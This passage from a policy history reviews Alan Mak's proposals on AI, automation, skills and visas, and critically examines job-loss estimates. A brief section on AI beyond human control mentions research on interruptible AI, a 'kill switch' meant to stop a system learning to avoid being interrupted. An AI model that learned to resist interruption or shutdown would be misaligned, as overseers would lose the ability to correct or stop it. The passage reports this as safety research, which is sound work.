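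Of Mak's proposals, the vaccines centre came closest to being built, although he dropped it from the 2017 pamphlet. In December 2018 ministers announced a Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre at Harwell in Oxfordshire. It was not a Catapult, and Harwell was not one of the two locations Mak had suggested. The Government put in more money to speed up the work during the Covid-19 pandemic, but the non-profit company behind the centre sold the unfinished site to Catalent, an American drug manufacturer, in April 2022. Official interest in vaccines went back to the 2014 Ebola outbreak, so Mak's proposal is not needed to explain it.

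Mak wanted an AI institute that would be a commercial hub for AI and robotics, but Britain instead gave the AI role to an existing body, the Alan Turing Institute. The Hall–Pesenti review recommended in October 2017 that the Turing, until then the national institute for data science, should cover AI as well, and it soon did. WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) records that by June 2018 the Government was also relying on three newer bodies for AI policy, including an Office for Artificial Intelligence. In July 2025 Kyle, as technology secretary, pressed the Turing to concentrate on defence and national security.

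The National Retraining Scheme was a manifesto promise, and Mak asked only whether ministers could still deliver it without a majority. The 2017 Budget funded it and a trial service opened in 2019, but in October 2020 the Department for Education merged the scheme into a wider skills fund.

**Visas.** Mak called for a fast-track visa, but he mostly defended two routes that already existed, one for entrepreneurs and one for people of "exceptional talent". The Government doubled the places on the exceptional talent route to 2,000 a year in November 2017 and replaced it with the Global Talent visa in February 2020. These changes were close to what Mak asked for, but universities and technology firms had been asking for them too.

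**The innovation principle.** The Conservatives did not enact Mak's general duty. The Environment Act 2021, passed while Mak was a government whip, instead requires ministers making environmental policy to have due regard to a set of principles that includes the precautionary principle. The closest policy to Mak's came from Labour. In October 2024 Kyle set up a Regulatory Innovation Office to get new technologies through the regulators faster, and in 2025 he made Lord Willetts its chair. Both men had been officers of Mak's group. The office is not backed by the kind of legal duty Mak proposed, and Labour had promised the office in its 2024 manifesto.

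Mak claims a more direct effect for a later report on the NHS, which the Centre for Policy Studies, another free-market think tank, published in 2018. According to his website, the Government endorsed its ten recommendations, and the "early successes" included the NHS App and a ban on buying fax machines. Mak can't be responsible for the app, because Jeremy Hunt, then Health Secretary, had already promised it in September 2017. His influence on the fax ban is more plausible, because he had campaigned specifically for it, and Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary who imposed it in December 2018, had spoken at the group's reception the year before.

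## How were AI, robotics and automation presented to MPs?

Mak presented AI to MPs in his Commons speech, his newspaper columns and his two Conservative publications. He described it as one of about a dozen technologies arriving together. He argued that it would make Britain more productive and increase its exports, as long as the country acted before its rivals. He expected some people to lose their jobs temporarily, and he wanted the state to regulate AI lightly.

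### One technology among eleven

In the 2016 report Mak listed AI alongside ten other fields: robotics, the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to the internet), autonomous vehicles, 3D printing, big data, nanotechnology, biotechnology, materials science, energy storage and quantum computing. He also named software that uses machine learning as one of three forces behind the whole revolution, along with automation and digital connectivity. By 2017 he had singled out AI and robotics as the revolution's "two most impactful" technologies.

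Mak wrote that AI would manage supply chains, analyse data and answer customers, but he didn't explain how it worked or what it could and couldn't yet do. The Science and Technology Committee covered this in a few paragraphs of its report. In machine learning, an algorithm processes large amounts of training data and finds a statistical rule that links inputs to the correct outputs. The systems of 2016 were narrow, meaning that each did one kind of task. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that March, could only play Go. Nobody had built a "general" AI with the range of a human mind, and experts disagreed about when anyone would, or whether it was possible.

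In the September debate, Kevin Hollinrake said AlphaGo had beaten Lee "five times in a row", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, but the score was 4–1. He went straight on to conclude that "machines will win and big business will win".

### Productivity and the race between countries

Mak thought AI could finally close Britain's productivity gap with its competitors. His best figure in 2016 was a Barclays estimate that £1.24 billion of extra investment in automation would add £60.5 billion to the value of British manufacturing over ten years. That is about £49 of added value for every pound invested, which ought to raise the question of why manufacturers weren't already investing more. Barclays based the estimate on a survey of manufacturers and its own modelling. Neither Mak nor the Committee, which also printed the estimate, questioned it.

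The figures were larger in 2017. In the pamphlet, Mak wrote that AI could add £630 billion to the economy by 2035, a figure that the Hall–Pesenti review had taken from the consultancy Accenture. In *Time to lead a new industrial revolution* (The Times, 2017), Mak and Schwab cited a study's estimate that AI would make GDP about 10% higher in 2030. This matches an estimate that PwC, another consultancy, had published that summer. Both firms advise companies on adopting AI, and their estimates depend on how widely companies adopt it.

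To explain the race, Mak told the story of the Qianlong Emperor, who wrote to George III in 1793 that China had no use for British manufactures, shortly before industrial Britain overtook it. He argued that China had since learned its lesson and that its "Made in China 2025" programme aimed to fill its factories with AI and robots. If Britain did not develop these technologies, he said, "somebody else will".

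It is less clear what winning would have meant. Mak cited DeepMind, VocalIQ, SwiftKey and Magic Pony as evidence that Britain was a good place to grow an AI company, but American companies had bought all four. Later in the same report he complained that too many British start-ups found it easier to "sell-up rather than scale-up". Stephen Kinnock had raised this problem in the debate, objecting to the sale of the chip designer ARM to a Japanese company and asking for a national-interest test in company law. Hollinrake asked him whether Britain should be able to buy foreign businesses but not sell its own. Mak wanted tax relief and more support for growing firms, which might have delayed some sales but would not have stopped any.

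### How many jobs were "at risk"?

Mak and Schwab began their Times article by saying that robots might not be coming to take your job, but AI was "definitely going to change how you do it". They reported a Bank of England warning that automation would transform millions of jobs. In the pamphlet a month later, Mak cited the same warning, this time saying that up to 15 million British jobs were "at risk of being lost". He also cited PwC's estimate that up to 30% of jobs could be at risk. In 2016 he had used the well-known figure that 47% of American jobs were at high risk within twenty years.

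The 47% figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford academics Frey and Osborne. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first judged by hand whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They then used an American government database of job descriptions to score occupations on nine traits they expected to be difficult to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that gives similar cases similar scores, on the traits and judgements for the 70 occupations, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70%, and 47% of American workers were in such occupations.

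"At risk" meant that machines could probably do the work at some point, which Frey and Osborne put at "perhaps a decade or two". The estimate did not consider whether employers would find the machines worth buying, or count any new jobs. Angus Knowles-Cutler of Deloitte, which had published the pair's British figures, told the Committee that they had worked "purely from a technology point of view", leaving out cost, practical difficulty and public resistance. Mak did not include this caveat. He also used the American figure and wrote that the implications for Britain were likely to be similar, although the Committee's report gave Frey and Osborne's own UK estimate of 35%.

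The Bank's figure of 15 million jobs came from a 2015 speech by its chief economist, Andrew Haldane. He followed Frey and Osborne's approach, but multiplied the number of people in each occupation by its probability of automation and added up the results. If two occupations employ 100 people each, with probabilities of 80% and 40%, Frey and Osborne would count 100 people at high risk, all in the first occupation. Haldane's method gives 80 plus 40, or 120. This helps to explain why the Bank's figure was nearly half of all British jobs when Frey and Osborne had found about a third.

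The main objection to all of this is that people with the same job title do different work. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn made this objection in a 2016 paper for the OECD, using a survey in which workers described their own tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but about three-quarters of these clerks did work involving teamwork or face-to-face contact. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn estimated the risk worker by worker, they found 9% of American jobs and 10% of British ones at high risk. Mak did not mention their paper, which came out some months before his report, and neither did the Committee in its chapter on jobs.

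Estimates based on tasks can still be high. PwC started from the same survey and reached its 30% with a different statistical model. The Office for National Statistics, which also considered tasks, put 7.4% of jobs in England, or about 1.5 million, at high risk in 2019. These estimates are so far apart that none deserved much confidence. Mak's three all came from the upper part of the range, even though he wanted MPs to be optimistic.

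### Would the losses be short-term?

Mak was optimistic despite the big numbers because he expected the unemployment to be temporary. In 2016 he wrote that the labour market "should be able to adapt" in the long term and that the rise in inequality was "probably limited to the short term". He did not say how long he expected the short term to last, or give evidence that it would be brief.

In 2017, Mak wrote that about half of American jobs had given way to new kinds of work every 60 to 90 years, while pay and conditions improved. This is good evidence that new jobs appear, but 60 years is longer than most careers, so it does little to show that the people who lose the old jobs get the new ones. He also cited a Siemens factory in Amberg, Germany, which had automated about three-quarters of its production and raised productivity by almost 1,000% over 25 years without shrinking its workforce.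 But a factory that makes so much more with the same staff may be taking orders from less automated factories, and jobs lost there would not show up in Amberg's figures.

Mak expected automation to reach mid-wage office jobs within five to ten years, leaving skilled and creative work at the top of the market and very low-paid work at the bottom. He thought older and poorer workers would find it hardest to retrain. In 2017 he noted that Uber's self-driving lorry had carried 50,000 cans of beer 120 miles across Colorado, and that Britain had more than 250,000 lorry drivers. He wanted Conservatives to promise that, once the deficit was gone, savings from automating public-sector administration would pay for more doctors, nurses, police officers and teachers. This would help public services, but clerks who lost their jobs could not easily retrain as nurses.

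Justin Madders had made the strongest reply in the September debate. He accepted that technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed in the long run, but he was "not prepared to take a chance" on things working out in 30 or 40 years. When the Conservative Tom Tugendhat pointed out that automation had made food and televisions cheaper, Madders answered that people still needed an income to buy them. The Committee was more cautious than either Mak or Madders. It reported that experts disagreed about whether total employment would fall. It also reported that one witness expected the effects to take several decades, while the consultancy McKinsey thought the change was happening ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution.

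More people in Britain had jobs in 2025 and 2026 than in 2016, so nothing close to a loss of 15 million jobs had happened. But some evidence from those years partly supports the worry about office work. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, found in 2025 that British firms whose work was most exposed to AI language models had cut staff relative to other firms, especially in junior posts. In a Morgan Stanley survey published in January 2026, British companies using AI reported that it had eliminated more jobs than it had created. Employers' national insurance and the minimum wage both rose in April 2025, which makes it hard to tell how much of the weak hiring AI caused.

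### The ethical questions

Mak wanted politicians to deal with people's fears about technology. In 2016 he wrote that concerns about privacy and the safety of driverless cars "should be addressed, not ignored", partly so that they did not dominate the debate and hold back useful products. He also warned that if inequality rose, poorer people might be unable to afford driverless cars and 3D printers at first.

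He also warned that cyber-attacks would matter more as Britain came to depend on AI and robots. Attackers had just used internet-connected household devices to knock Twitter, Spotify and other popular websites offline, and government research had found that two-thirds of large British businesses were targets of cyber-attacks in 2015.

In the pamphlet, Mak described a driverless car that must either hit a child who has stepped into the road or swerve and probably injure its passengers. He said regulators would have to find an answer but did not suggest one. The Committee had considered whether the owner, the manufacturer or the people who wrote the software would pay after a crash. The Government had already proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to cover cars while they drove themselves, and leaving the courts to decide who was at fault.

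Mak illustrated concerns about privacy with the new advertising screen at Piccadilly Circus in London, which had hidden cameras to track cars and pedestrians. He thought the rules on collecting and using data would become as important as trade union law. He also considered the "Three Laws of Robotics" from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, under which a robot may not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. He wrote that real AI and robotics would be "far too complex and diverse" for such simple rules, and that governments would have to take up the problems Asimov had explored.

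He left out two problems that the Committee treated as urgent. The first was bias. Google's photo app had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, and a system trained mostly on white faces would be worse at recognising others. The second was that AI systems could rarely give reasons for their decisions, which matters far more in a hospital than in a game of Go. Labour's Chi Onwurah, a former electrical engineer, did talk about the power of algorithms in the September debate. She had been told that a well-known dating site had tuned its matching algorithm for short-term relationships because they brought in more revenue, and she pointed out that its customers had no way to check.

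### A commission, but no "aggressive limits"

Mak supported oversight of AI. In 2016 he backed the Committee's proposal for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, and said it was "vital" to start developing principles to govern the technology. In the same paragraph he told the Government to resist any calls for "aggressive limits on innovation", arguing that other countries would not hesitate to take the economic advantage.

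The Committee also thought it too soon for regulations covering the whole field, so its position was closer to Mak's than his warning suggests. Mak supported its proposed commission, but argued against strict limits before the commission had met. He repeated that it would examine the "social, ethical and legal implications" of AI, but left out that it would also advise the Government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression".

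His 2017 proposal, a National Advisory Council on AI and Robotics, was weaker. The council would "co-ordinate engagement" on policy and regulation, and would be based at the AI and robotics institute he was also proposing. Because the institute was meant to turn research into products, the council would have worked alongside the industry it was meant to advise on.

In the epilogue, Mak hoped Britain would set "global gold-standards" for the ethics and regulation of these technologies, much as Greenwich had set the world's time. This is hard to combine with light-touch regulation, because a country that wants others to copy its rules has to write some early. He may have had in mind rules that mainly helped new products reach the market, which could satisfy both aims.

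The Government replied to the Committee on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016). Instead of setting up the commission, it announced in the November 2017 Budget a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise ministers on data and AI.

### AI beyond human control

Mak did not discuss the possibility of AI escaping human control in either publication. When he told the Commons that technology was not "an external force over which we have no control", he was talking about what policy could do. No other speaker in the debate raised the possibility of AI escaping control. Near the end of the 2017 pamphlet, Mak wrote cheerfully that it was "impossible to resist the rise of the machines", so Britain should let them lift its economy.

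Mak knew that some people worried about AI. In the pamphlet he quoted Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, as saying there would be "fewer and fewer jobs" that a robot could not do better, and said that Musk was right in many ways. Musk had told American state governors in July 2017, four months before the pamphlet came out, that AI was a risk to the existence of human civilisation, but Mak used only the warning about jobs.

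The Committee's report, which he had read and cited, also raised the issue. It quoted Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who called dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction "potentially our worst mistake ever". It described work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch", which would let people interrupt an AI system repeatedly without it learning to avoid interruption. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records that two university centres that study threats to humanity's survival, one at Oxford and one at Cambridge, had sent in evidence.

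Even so, the Committee wrote only a couple of sentences about superintelligent machines and made no recommendation on them. Its interim chair, Tania Mathias, said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in Star Wars, according to WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016). Mak's silence on the subject was normal for British politics in 2016.

Mak's silence on a more immediate problem, which the Committee covered at more length, is harder to excuse. Engineers had no reliable way to check that a system would keep working as intended if it went on learning after its release. This problem did not depend on superintelligence, and it applied to the autonomous vehicles and drones that Mak wanted regulators to allow into use early.

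MPs who wanted to go further into AI could soon join the separate APPG on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Conservative Stephen Metcalfe and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones. Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat* describes evidence meetings at which experts and companies answer questions on a set topic, with a report published after each. These gave members a more thorough education in AI than receptions and panels could. However, the group relied on some of the same companies. Deloitte supported both groups, and PwC, the source of the 30% forecast, supported the newer one. King's College London listed the AI group's subjects as Britain's strengths in the field, employment, standards and regulation, data, and public engagement, but again not human control of AI as a separate item.
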